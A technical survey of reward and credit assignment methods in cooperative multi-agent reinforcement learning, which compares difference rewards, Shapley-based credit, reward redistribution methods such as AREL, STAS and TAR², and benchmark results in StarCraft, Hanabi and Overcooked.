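| Turn | Move | Reward | Stored reward | Stored next state | Program writes it to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X hints at Y's 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | X's view on turn 3 | On turn 3 |
| 2 | Y plays the 1 | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Y's view on turn 4 | On turn 4 |
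| 3 | X hints at Y's 2 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | X's view of the final position | At the end |
| 4 | Y plays the 2 | 1 | 1 | Y's view of the final position | At the end |

When X gives the first hint, Y's reward isn't known yet, so the program puts X's view, move and reward in a temporary buffer. When X's turn comes again, the program adds up the rewards since the hint and writes the finished transition to the replay memory, one round late. The players have no later turn after their moves on turns 3 and 4, so for these moves the program adds up the rewards until the game ends and uses each player's view of the final position as the next state. The DQN update stays the same. The players have to share their rewards only during training.

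An n-step target also includes later rewards, but Bredell and colleagues define it over a single player's own turns. With three players and n = 2, the target for a move on turn 1 uses the rewards from turns 1 and 4, while the credit-cognisant reward uses those from turns 1, 2 and 3. In the stack game, their n-step target for X's first hint would use the rewards from turns 1 and 3, which are both 0. If an n-step target counted every player's rewards and n equalled the number of players, it would cover the same turns as the credit-cognisant reward and end in the same state, differing only in how it discounts.

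### Colourless Hanabi

In the three-card game, Bredell and colleagues used tables of Q-values and ran each method 50 times. Both methods learned to win, but ordinary Q-learning took much longer, and only Q-learning with the credit-cognisant reward settled on the two-turn strategy.

Bredell and colleagues then turned to deep Q-learning on a simplified version of the card game Hanabi. Two players share a deck of 20 cards and try to stack one card of each rank from 1 to 5, again seeing only each other's hands. A hint reveals every card of one rank in the other player's hand. The players can give only eight hints without replenishing them, and they lose after three wrong plays. The researchers trained each method 20 times for 100,000 games, with both players sharing one network, and evaluated the policies over 1,000 games.

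| Method | Average score out of 5 | Perfect games | Discards as a share of moves | Discount factor γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.88 | 0% | 76% | 0.7 |
| n-step DQN | 2.33 | 0% | 58% | 0.3 |
| DQN with credit-cognisant reward | 4.98 | 98.1% | 11% | 0.5 |
| Recurrent DQN | 3.56 | 19.7% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Recurrent DQN with credit-cognisant reward | 4.94 | 95.7% | 12% | 0.1 |

Most of plain DQN's moves were discards, and its score fell as training went on. The recurrent DQN did better but took risks. About a quarter of its moves were wrong plays, and it played cautiously only when it had few lives left. DQN with the credit-cognisant reward learned fastest and varied least between runs.

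### What the new reward changes

The large improvement does not show that the method identifies each player's contribution. In the stack game, each player's stored rewards add up to 2, which is the team's score. The credit-cognisant reward is the team reward, collected over a round instead of a single move. Standard independent Q-learning already gives every agent the team reward. The comparison methods in these experiments gave each reward only to the player who moved, so a player that gave perfect hints all game would have stored only zeros. The results therefore show how much performance drops when an agent's rewards leave out those of its teammates.

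Bredell and colleagues changed the reward and the next state together and did not test them separately, so we don't know how much each change contributed to the gain in Hanabi. In the three-card game, we can work out what each would do alone. If the program changed only the next state, the winning hint would have a reward of 0 and the game would be over at the player's next turn, so the hint's target would always be 0. If it changed only the reward, the target would be 1 plus the discounted value of the position right after the hint, which can count the same winning play twice. Changing the reward is therefore essential in that game, and changing the next state as well prevents the double counting.

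The sum also credits a move with points it did not help to earn. Suppose X hints at Y's 1 and Y's 2 on earlier turns, and then discards a useless card just before Y plays the 2. The discard is stored in memory with a reward of 1, although Y would have played the 2 whatever X did. The discard's difference reward would be 0. The extra credit adds noise, as any team reward does, and the noise grows with the number of players whose rewards go into the sum. The credit doesn't push X towards discarding, because any other move would also have earned the 1.

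The game is also an easy test of memory over time, since a hint can be useful on the next turn. Bredell and colleagues tuned the discount factor for each method, and the best value for the recurrent DQN with the new reward was 0.1. This means a point earned in the next round counts for a tenth of one earned in the current round, so the network hardly needed to plan beyond a single exchange of hint and play. Full Hanabi has five colours and allows more players, so hints can take several rounds to become useful.

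### Earlier decisions as teammates

Credit over time and credit between agents are closely related, as Agogino and Tumer showed in 2004. They rewrote a problem with one agent and several steps as a problem with many agents and one step. Each state has its own learner, called a node, which only chooses the move to make in that state. The original agent follows the nodes' choices, and the sum of the rewards along its path becomes the nodes' team reward.

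A node can then learn from a difference reward, where its default action sends the agent to a dead end and it earns nothing more. Suppose a drone earns 1, 0, 4 and 2 points in four steps, for a total of 7. If the node in charge of the third step had taken its default action, the drone would have earned only 1, so the node's difference reward is 7 − 1 = 6. This is the sum of the rewards from the third step onwards, which is the return used in Monte Carlo estimation, a standard single-agent method.

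The node can't compute this return until the episode ends. If it instead estimates the unknown later rewards from the Q-values in the next state, its difference reward becomes r + max Q(s′, a′), the Q-learning target without discounting. If it ignores the later rewards, it learns only from the immediate 4 points. That signal is easy to learn from, but it doesn't reflect where the node's move leads. Agogino and Tumer warn that although ignoring the future is an obvious mistake in a single-agent problem, an equally misaligned reward can look reasonable in a large team.

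For a team with several steps, they propose one node for each combination of agent and state, so three drones on a grid of 100 squares would need 300 nodes. The difference reward then covers the rest of the episode:

Σ [R_t − R_t without the agent's move],

where the sum runs from the step of the move to the end. This formula avoids the two-door problem for the same reason that differencing Q-values does: it compares everything that follows the choice of door instead of one step at a time.

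Sharing rewards across both teammates and time makes the counterfactual harder to compute. When a lone agent stops, all later rewards become zero, but in a team the others carry on, and the program has to work out what they would have earned without that agent for the rest of the episode. Agogino and Tumer outlined this case, without testing it, two years before they published QUICR-learning.

### One reward for a whole episode

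The problem is hardest when the team receives a single reward at the end. Suppose three drones fly for four steps and learn only after landing that the team earned 20 points. The program must then divide the 20 points among their twelve actions. It could train a model to predict the total from everything the drones saw and did, then use the model's internal parts as rewards. Three methods do this, and they differ in how finely they divide the total.

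Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide it over time only. Their method, AREL, uses attention layers, which compute a weighted average of their inputs and learn the weights. For each step, a first layer combines a drone's observation with its own earlier ones. A second layer combines the results for all drones at that step. The network then adds up the drones' results, so it makes no difference which of several identical drones is in which place, and outputs one reward r̂_t per step. Training shrinks

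loss = (1/T) (Σ r̂_t − total)² + ω × variance of the r̂_t,

where T is the number of steps and ω sets the strength of the second term. The first term makes the rewards add up to the total. The second favours even rewards, because a model that put all 20 points on the last step would fit the total perfectly and help nobody. Too much of it is harmful as well: in one task, rewards were much lower with ω = 0 and with very large ω.

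AREL might give the four steps 4, 2, 6 and 8 points, and all three drones would receive the same 4 points for the first step. Another method still has to separate the drones' contributions. In StarCraft, Xiao and colleagues use QMIX for this, training it on these rewards as if they were ordinary team rewards. As in Ren and colleagues' method, the program recalculates the step rewards each time it draws an episode from memory.

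Xiao and colleagues extended the guarantee for return-equivalent rewards from one agent to a team. The extended guarantee holds only if the first term of the loss is exactly zero, which a trained network rarely achieves, so in StarCraft they mixed 80% of the predicted rewards with 20% of the original reward at the end of the episode. On one map, using the predicted rewards alone lowered the win rate by about 10%.

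Their tests included three tasks with 15 simulated particles, such as pushing a large ball to a landmark. AREL earned the highest average reward in all three, while a version of RUDDER for teams failed to learn them. AREL also had the highest win rate on two of three StarCraft maps and roughly tied with another attention-based method on the third. Removing the layer that compares agents lowered the reward considerably in the ball-pushing task, so information about teammates helped the model even though it outputs only one reward per step.

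### A reward for every agent at every step

*STAS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides the total over both agents and steps. For each step, it estimates every agent's Shapley value, which is the agent's contribution averaged over every order in which the team could form. The estimates again come from attention layers. To find out what drone 1 adds to drone 2 alone, the program hides drone 3 from the layer and takes the layer's output for drone 1. It repeats this for a few random groups of teammates and averages the results. Three random groups worked nearly as well as five, but a single group gave worse and less stable results. The loss is the squared difference between the episode's total and the sum of all the estimates, of which there are twelve in the drone example.

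The network is trained only on the full team's total reward. No episode in the data shows what drones 1 and 2 would have earned without drone 3, so the network's output for a partial team is never checked. Many sets of twelve numbers add up to 20, and which one the network learns depends largely on its architecture.

To check whether the credits made sense, Chen and colleagues compared each predator's credit with its closeness to the prey over 1,000 episodes of a task where three predators chase prey. The correlation was 0.36 for STAS, 0.27 for SQDDPG (an earlier method that uses Shapley values in a critic), −0.16 for QMIX and about 0 for COMA. STAS had the highest correlation, but it was still weak, and closeness to the prey is only a rough measure of contribution.

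Each agent then learns from its own credits with PPO. Chen and colleagues do not prove that this preserves the best joint policy, and exact Shapley values would not guarantee it either, as the drones' opening position showed.

The clearest result comes from the game Alice & Bob. Both agents start in locked rooms. Alice must pick up a key that opens Bob's door, and Bob must then pick up a key that opens hers. The team earns 200 points if they reach a treasure together, and the agents learn their total reward only at the end. STAS reached the treasure in 90% of episodes after 30,000 episodes. SQDDPG started to improve only after 60,000 and reached 65%, while COMA never found the treasure. STAS also beat QMIX, COMA and SQDDPG in the predator task and in a task where agents spread out over landmarks. But those three methods don't redistribute rewards over time, so these tests can't separate the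 benefit of sharing credit between agents from the benefit of spreading it over steps, as a comparison with AREL would have.

### Shares that always add up

In AREL and STAS, the rewards add up to the total only as well as the model has learned to predict it. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called TAR² that divides the total into shares instead. Agent i's credit at step t is

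r_i,t = w_i,t × w_t × total.

The step weights w_t add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights w_i,t add up to 1 within each step. The table shows one way to divide the drones' 20 points, with each drone's weight in brackets.

| Step | Step weight | Points for the step | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 (0.5) | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.25) |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) | 0 (0) |
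| 3 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 (0) | 3 (0.5) | 3 (0.5) |
| 4 | 0.4 | 8 | 2 (0.25) | 2 (0.25) | 4 (0.5) |
| Total | 1 | 20 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The credits add up to 20 even if the weights are bad. A later paper on the same method, *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), enforces this with a separate step that rescales the network's raw scores. The weights lie between 0 and 1, so when the total is positive, no agent can get a credit below 0, even if it harms the team.

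Both papers claim a much stronger guarantee, that the best policy under the new rewards is also best under the original ones. They argue that TAR² is a form of potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a potential Φ(s) to each reward. Kapoor and colleagues define agent i's potential as the episode's total reward multiplied by the sum of the agent's weights so far, so the change in potential from one step to the next is the agent's credit.

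But a potential has to be a function of the state, and this one depends on how the episode ends. Two episodes can pass through the same state and have different totals, which would give the state two potentials. If a potential could depend on more than the state, the theorem wouldn't rule out any extra reward, because every extra reward is the change in its own running total. That includes the bonus that taught a learner to ride a bicycle in circles.

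The two doors give a counterexample. Suppose door A still leads to 10 points for the teammates, but the site behind door B is worth 8 points instead of 5. Suppose also that the weights give drone 1 a tenth of the total after door A, where its teammates take the photographs, and nine tenths after door B, where it takes the photograph itself. Kapoor and colleagues define the new reward as the original reward plus the credits.

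| What drone 1 learns from | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 8 |
| Credits alone | 1 | 7.2 |
| Team reward plus credits | 11 | 15.2 |

With either version of the new reward, drone 1 prefers door B, which earns the team 2 fewer points. With a better model, drone 1 might get credit for opening door A, but the 2025 paper says the guarantee holds however accurate the model is.

The credits can change the direction of an agent's average policy-gradient update, although the papers also claim that they preserve it. The proof shows that an agent's credits in an episode add up to the total reward multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, but this number differs between episodes. If drone 1 opens each door half the time, the team reward raises the score for door A by 0.25 × (10 − 8) = 0.5 on average, while the credits lower it by 0.25 × (7.2 − 1) = 1.55.

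Without discounting, the guarantee does hold if each agent's total credit is a fixed fraction of the team's total reward in every episode, such as a third for each drone. An agent's credits can still vary over time, but their total no longer reflects how much it contributed.

### How well TAR² performed

Although the proof fails, TAR² did better than several alternatives when Kapoor and colleagues tested it. They used one battle, five marines against six, in SMAClite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark. With both independent PPO and MAPPO, agents trained with TAR² beat those trained with AREL, with the reward split equally over the steps, or with the whole reward given at the end. They did not beat agents trained on the game's own reward at every step, which the other methods never received. The reward model needed 2,000 episodes of training before the policies started to learn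 from it. Kapoor and colleagues note that AREL did not seem to need this early training with methods such as QMIX, which learn from a replay memory.

*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extends the comparison to three SMAClite battles and three tasks in a football simulator, using MAPPO to train the agents in each. TAR² earned the highest rewards in all six. STAS generally outperformed AREL, whose performance collapsed in one football task. Agents trained with rewards split equally across agents and steps stopped improving early. In football, agents trained with TAR² matched or beat agents that received rewards at every step.

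Tests that removed one component at a time are more informative about why the method works. Without the rescaling step, learning became unstable and reached worse policies, so exact totals seem to help in practice even though they don't guarantee the right policy. Performance also dropped when the model no longer received information about how the episode ended. Removing an extra training task, in which the model predicts the agents' actions, made learning slower and more variable.

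In the StarCraft and football tests of AREL and TAR², the researchers created the delay by withholding the rewards that the game gives at every step and giving their sum at the end. The total is therefore a sum of step rewards, as in the robot tests of Ren and colleagues. This suits a model that splits the total into step rewards. Alice & Bob suits such a model less well because neither key is worth anything without the other. Of these three methods, only STAS has published results on it.

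## What if agents duplicate each other or must act together?

A difference reward removes one agent at a time, so it works poorly when the value of an action depends on whether a teammate does the same thing. For example, if two drones photograph the same 10-point site, both have difference rewards of 0. Each 0 is correct because the team would lose nothing if that drone alone left, but neither reward reflects the 10 points the team would lose if both left. Suppose each flight to the site also subtracts 1 point from the team's reward. The team earns 8 with both drones and 9 with one, so both difference rewards are −1 and each drone learns to stay at home. If they learn this at the same pace, nobody photographs the site and the team earns 0.

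A different problem arises when a task needs several agents at once. If a site earns points only when drones photograph it together, a drone that arrives alone has a difference reward of 0, so it has no reason to wait for a teammate.

The more agents a task requires, the less often enough of them meet by chance. If each of 12 robots has an independent 5% chance of being near a given point at a given moment, at least one is there 46% of the time, at least three are there 2% of the time, and at least six are there about once in 90,000 moments.

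### Imagined copies

Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, designed a reward for such "tightly coupled" tasks. Instead of removing the agent, the program adds n imagined copies of it:

D++_i(n) = [R(with n extra copies of agent i) − R(s, a)] / n.

Suppose a site is worth 10 points and needs three drones. When drone 1 is there alone, adding one copy of it changes nothing, but adding two completes the task, so drone 1 gets 10/2 = 5. Once a teammate arrives, one copy is enough and the reward is 10. When the third drone arrives, extra copies add nothing and D++ falls to 0, but the ordinary difference reward is 10. The program therefore computes both rewards and uses the larger. It tries one copy, then two, and so on, until the reward is no longer zero.

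Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to observe points of interest together. In two set-ups, 12 identical robots explored ten points that needed three or six observers each. In the other two, nine robots of three types explored 15 points that each needed a particular mix of types. The robots' neural networks learned by evolution, not Q-learning. D++ outperformed both the team reward and difference rewards, which performed worse as the tasks needed more robots or more types.

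However, D++ can misalign an agent's reward with the team's. Suppose drone 1 can wait at the three-drone site, where no teammate is coming, or photograph a 4-point site alone. D++ gives it a reward of 5 for waiting and 4 for the photograph, so the drone waits and the team earns nothing.

Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2020), study a version of this problem where agents must watch every side of a polygon. An agent alone at a triangle needs two partners, and one at a hexagon needs five. D++ gives the agent half the triangle's value or a fifth of the hexagon's, so the agent prefers a hexagon worth more than 2.5 times as much, even if five partners are unlikely to come. Zerbel and Tumer let an outside supervisor choose the imagined partners. The supervisor can suggest useful partners at the triangle and idle ones at the hexagon, which reduces the hexagon's reward to 0. Teams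 with such suggestions learned the desired behaviour more reliably.

Copies also fail if a site needs one drone with a camera, one with radar and one with a thermal sensor, because extra cameras can't replace the other sensors. In Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer's *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* (2019), each agent tracks which types of imagined partner have led to a reward and picks those types more often. With three types of rover, this method learned to coordinate and standard D++ did not. It also beat choosing partners at random by over 40%. The failure of standard D++ conflicts with the good results that Rahmattalabi and colleagues reported for mixed teams. Dixit and colleagues trained with policy gradients instead of evolution, which may account for some of the difference.

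D++ needs a reward function that the program can evaluate with extra agents. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) gives agents an extra reward for coordinated exploration instead of using task-specific rewards.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with duplication by considering every group an agent could have joined. Let v(C) be what a group C would earn by itself. Agent i's Shapley value is

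Sh_i = Σ_C [|C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)],

where N is the number of agents and the sum runs over all groups C that leave out i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of C come before i if the team assembles in a random order.

For the two drones at the 10-point site, v is 0 for the empty group and 10 for any other group. If drone 1 comes first, it adds 10, and if it comes second, it adds 0. The average is 5, and by symmetry drone 2 also gets 5. The difference reward counts only the case in which the agent comes last, so it gives both drones 0.

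| Drones at a 10-point site | Team reward | Difference reward | D++ (or difference reward, if larger) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both there, one is enough | 10 | 0 each | 0 each | 5 each |
| Both there, two are needed | 10 | 10 each | 10 each | 5 each |
| Drone 1 there alone, two are needed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The last row shows that the Shapley value does not help a drone waiting for a partner, because if the whole team earns nothing from the site, every smaller group earns nothing from it too. Of the three signals, only D++ rewards an action that has not yet earned the team anything.

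### Sampling groups

Computing exact Shapley values for a team requires the reward of every possible group of its agents. A team of N agents has 2^N groups, which is 8 for three drones, 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty. Difference rewards for thirty drones need only 31 rewards. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent at a time for this reason.

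The usual remedy is to draw M random orders and average what the agent adds in each. For a drone that shares the 10-point site, each sample is 10 or 0. The estimate is correct on average, but with five samples it is typically off by 2.2 points. The program has to draw random orders, or draw groups of teammates and weight them to match. In a team of three, an agent comes first, second or last a third of the time each, but if the program picked each of the four possible groups of teammates equally often, the agent would come second half the time.

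Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Shapley Q-value*, applied this to Q-values. Their algorithm, SQDDPG, trains a network to predict directly what an agent adds to a group, given the state and the group's actions. The average over M random groups is the agent's Shapley Q-value. The networks learn from a replay memory by shrinking the squared TD error of the sum,

[r + γ Σ Q_i(s′, a′_i) − Σ Q_i(s, a_i)]²,

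which resembles VDN's loss. Only the sum has a target, so the data do not check how the network divides it, a weakness that STAS, the later Shapley method that also spreads credit over time, shares.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested SQDDPG on three tasks. When three agents had to spread out over three targets, it learned faster than the other methods, and more samples sped it up further. One sample eventually did nearly as well, so the researchers used one in the other tasks. In a task where three predators chased a prey, they measured the correlation between each predator's credit and the inverse of its distance to the prey. It was 0.32 for SQDDPG, 0.13 for COMA and at most 0.05 for the others. In a traffic simulation with up to 20 cars, SQDDPG avoided all collisions in 87.0% of episodes, compared with 85.3% for COMA and 65.0% for independent learners. With up to five cars, four of the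 five methods avoided all collisions in about 93% of episodes.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that SQDDPG treats agents as if they acted one after another. They trained an ordinary critic on the team reward and represented absent agents by replacing their actions with a default. For each agent, the program samples five groups per step and averages the changes in the critic's output. Each unit has its own recurrent Q-network, which learns to predict this credit:

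loss = (Q_i − estimated Shapley credit)².

They trained on six StarCraft II maps against the "very difficult" computer opponent. All methods except SQDDPG won at least 95% of battles on the two easiest maps. The table gives average win percentages on the other four.

| Battle | QMIX | COMA | SQDDPG | Shapley Counterfactual Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots per side | 100 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
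| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots per side | 90 | 15 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots per side | 67 | 3 | 1 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

After seeing the result, Li, Kuang and colleagues attributed the loss on the second map to its simple tactics. They argued that there is little need for cooperation because every unit should attack the colossus first. A more direct test replaced the Shapley credit with the effect of removing one agent. The Shapley version won more often on the two easiest maps but had no advantage in the battle with two stalkers and three zealots. Its win rates also varied less between runs.

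The default action was a vector of zeros, which is not one of the units' actions, so the critic had to estimate values for inputs unlike its training data. The mismatch was greater when the program replaced several units' actions at once. In Moghaddasi's tests on the wildfire simulator, a critic estimated values badly even for one agent's ordinary actions.

### Adding up or staying aligned

Shapley credits always add up to what the full team earned minus what an empty team would earn. This is useful for dividing a payment, but it can keep an agent from making a move that would help the team, as in the drones' opening position.

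Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the team does as well as possible if every agent maximises its own Shapley Q-value. Their theory assumes that two separate groups always earn at least as much together as they would in total apart. The two drones at the 10-point site break this condition, because each would earn 10 alone but they earn only 10 together. Wang, Zhang and colleagues admit that real applications cannot guarantee the condition.

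The argument can fail even when the condition holds. Suppose drone 2 is waiting at a 10-point site that needs two drones, and drone 1 can either join drone 2 or photograph a 6-point site alone.

| Drone 1's choice | Team reward | Drone 1's difference reward | Drone 1's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join drone 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Photograph the 6-point site | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under Shapley credit, drone 1 goes to the 6-point site, and the team loses 4 points. The proof wrongly replaces the maximum of the summed credits with the sum of each agent's maximum. That replacement is valid only if each agent's credit depends on its own action alone, but drone 2's credit falls from 5 to 0 when drone 1 leaves.

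No other way of dividing the reward avoids this conflict entirely. Suppose two drones' credits x_1 and x_2 add up to R, and each credit changes by exactly as much as R when that drone alone changes its action. Then x_1 = R − h_1(a_2) and x_2 = R − h_2(a_1), where neither subtracted term can depend on the drone's own action. Adding the two equations gives

R = h_1(a_2) + h_2(a_1).

The team reward must therefore be the sum of one part for each drone, which rules out both duplication and coupling. We can give each drone half of the team reward, so that its credit rises whenever R rises, but that brings back all the noise from its teammate.

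For Q-learning, alignment matters more than having the credits add up, because each agent compares only its own actions. Shapley credit can still be worth using when other signals are so noisy or unstable that they do more harm than its wrong incentive, as may have happened in the harder StarCraft battles.

### An agent's own actions as the players

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values to assign credit over time. The "players" are one agent's actions in one episode. To value a group of actions, the program redraws them from a baseline policy, reruns the episode and subtracts the new return from the original one. Steps that still match the original episode keep their original outcomes, including any luck, and the program simulates the rest again.

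Suppose a drone earns 1 point if it recharges and then photographs a site, and the baseline policy gets each step right half the time. In a successful episode, redrawing either action alone from the baseline lowers the reward by 0.5 on average, and redrawing both lowers it by 0.75. Each action's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.375, so a single episode gives recharging as much credit as the photograph.

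Li, Lee and Bareinboim set four requirements and prove that this credit meets them:

- An action that did not affect the outcome gets zero credit.
- An action that did affect it gets some credit.
- An action gets more credit when the baseline it is compared with is more probable.
- With the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of default action does in a difference reward. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. All 13 steps got nearly equal credit against a random baseline, but the steps after the door got almost none when the baseline could already navigate.

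The paper also claims that the new rewards preserve the best policy. With a fixed baseline, the credits add up to the original return minus the baseline's return, so the claim holds for their total. In training, however, the baseline is the agent's own current policy, so the expected total is 0 for every policy and cannot identify the best one. The paper further claims that the average policy-gradient update stays the same, but this is false in the drone example. If the drone gets each step right half the time, its average update towards taking the photograph is 25% too small. The update still points in the right direction, because the right action has the higher average credit in both steps.

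The tests compared the method, built on PPO, with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit-assignment methods, including RUDDER. The first task lasted 100 steps, and the agent's first action led to one of two branches. In one branch the agent's final action decided the reward, and in the other a coin flip did. Over 50 runs, several other methods matched or beat the new one when rewards had no added noise. With substantial noise, the new method beat all the others, because reusing the original random outcomes cancels much of the noise.

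The other task was a chain of up to 25 correct actions with a reward only at the end. At every step, a shortcut worth about half as much was available. Each run started with one successful episode in its replay memory. The performance of every other method had collapsed by a chain length of 15. The new method kept learning on longer chains, but only if the program also replayed the parts of episodes with the largest credits more often. Its performance fell on the longest chains because a group of redrawn actions rarely preserves the whole correct path.

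The reruns require extra experience. In the noisy task, the program made one rerun per episode, which doubled the steps per episode, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes. In the chain task, it made 16 reruns per episode and saved no experience overall. Both tasks had a single agent and a small table of states.

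## Which method learns faster and more stably in published comparisons?

The experiments in earlier sections used different tasks, learners and amounts of experience, so we cannot rank the methods by their results. To show that a reward signal helps, researchers have to change that signal and keep the rest of the learner the same, including the networks, the update rule and any replay memory. They also have to tune the baseline as carefully as the new method, repeat each run with enough random seeds to separate the effect from luck, and compare the methods after the same amount of experience, counting any extra simulator steps needed for counterfactuals.

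### A test that changes only the credit

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) includes a test that meets most of these conditions. In one level of the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs, so a supplier has to pass ingredients across it to a cook, who puts them into a pot. Each delivered soup earns 20 points, and a reward program written by a language model adds smaller bonuses for intermediate steps. Whenever the cook added an ingredient to the pot, one version of the program gave the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5, while the other gave the cook all 6. Both versions used the same MAPPO learner, five seeds and 409,600 steps of experience.

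Teams with shared credit scored about 68 points per episode, while teams in which only the cook received credit scored 0.4. Useful ingredient placements also fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier had no reason to continue. The team's total bonus for each event was the same in both versions, so the gap can only come from who received the bonus.

A one-step difference reward would split this bonus the same way the failed version did. When the cook adds an ingredient, replacing the supplier's action in that step with "do nothing" doesn't change the reward, so the supplier gets 0 and the cook gets 6. As with the two doors, the supplier made the reward possible but acted too early to get credit for it.

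Five seeds were plenty to detect an effect this large, but they are too few for most others. Over a different set of five seeds, the same reward program averaged 87.2 points, 19 more than in this test, and a hand-written reward averaged 65.6. The scores of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 30, so the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 19, almost as large as the program's 21.6-point lead over the hand-written reward. Halving that error would take 20 seeds per method.

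The comparison also depends on how long the agents train. The program's lead over another reward designed by a language model was 22.1 points after 409,600 steps, but only 4.9 after twice as many. In a foraging game, agents trained with a hand-written reward had nearly twice the average score over training of agents trained with the task reward alone, but finished slightly lower, at 0.664 against 0.704. The learning curves also leave out the experience used to design the rewards, which was up to six full training runs per task for each language-model method.

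### COMA and QMIX in StarCraft

The StarCraft II combat benchmark comes from Rashid and colleagues' work on QMIX and has 14 battles, with 2 to 27 learning units on the team. The researchers ran each method five times per battle. The table gives the median percentage of test battles won near the end of training for five of the battles, followed by the average of the medians over all 14. The scripted rule has every unit attack the nearest enemy until that enemy dies, then the next one.

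| Battle | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots per side | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots per side | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots per side | 21 | 31 | 91 | 97 | 81 |
| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings per side | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
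| Average over all 14 battles | 31.4 | 17.5 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 19.1 |

COMA was the weakest learning method and won slightly less often than the scripted rule. But these results do not isolate the effect of its counterfactual baseline, because COMA also used each episode far less than the Q-learning methods did. COMA is on-policy and trained on eight new episodes at a time, then discarded them. The Q-learning methods, which are off-policy, kept the latest 5,000 episodes and trained on a batch of 32 after each new one, so they used each episode about 32 times.

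Rashid and colleagues also tested whether the architecture of COMA's critic explained the performance gap between COMA and QMIX. They rebuilt the critic to resemble QMIX's networks, which made little difference in the two battles they tested. Giving the new critic the full state lowered performance in one of those battles. They left the cause of the gap between Q-learning and policy gradients as an open question.

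Better credit assignment does not fully explain QMIX's lead over VDN either. QMIX can combine the agents' values nonlinearly, but in most time steps of these battles it learned something close to a weighted sum. A mixing network with two linear layers performed almost as well as the full version, while one with a single linear layer did worse in two of three battles. The two linear networks can represent the same functions, so the extra layer must help by making training easier. Wider or deeper agent networks also improved VDN's results, though not to QMIX's level.

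### Tuned baselines and more tasks

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks with five seeds each. They tuned every algorithm separately for each group of tasks, using one task from the group. They gave the on-policy algorithms ten times as much experience as the off-policy ones, arguing that on-policy algorithms cannot reuse old data but run quickly in a fast simulator. The comparison between the two families therefore does not test sample efficiency.

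The on-policy methods, which include COMA and the closely related MAA2C, had equal budgets. Both COMA and MAA2C use a central critic, but MAA2C's critic estimates only the value of the state. The table gives the highest average return each method reached during training.

| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO | Independent Q-learning | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent tells another where to go | −30.4 | −10.7 | −10.7 | −18.4 | −11.6 |
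| StarCraft, 3 stalkers and 5 zealots per side | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 16.4 | 19.7 |
| StarCraft, 2 stalkers against 1 spine crawler | 11.0 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Three agents collecting food on a 10 × 10 grid | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Four robots delivering warehouse shelves | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

COMA scored below MAA2C in all 19 tasks other than the simple matrix games. It also scored below independent Q-learning in 15 of them, even though it trained on ten times as much experience. In 2017, by contrast, Foerster and colleagues found that COMA beat a method whose critic estimates the state's value in all four StarCraft battles they tested. Better-tuned baselines and a wider range of tasks may explain the difference.

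Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual advantage had very high variance. This fits Moghaddasi's wildfire tests, where the critic's errors were many times larger than the credit.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms, including COMA, on 21 tasks without enemy teams, such as foraging, warehouse delivery and Overcooked, with five seeds each. Every algorithm got the same number of steps on a given task, but tuning was not equalised, because COMA, MAPPO, MAA2C and QMIX kept the default settings of a code library.

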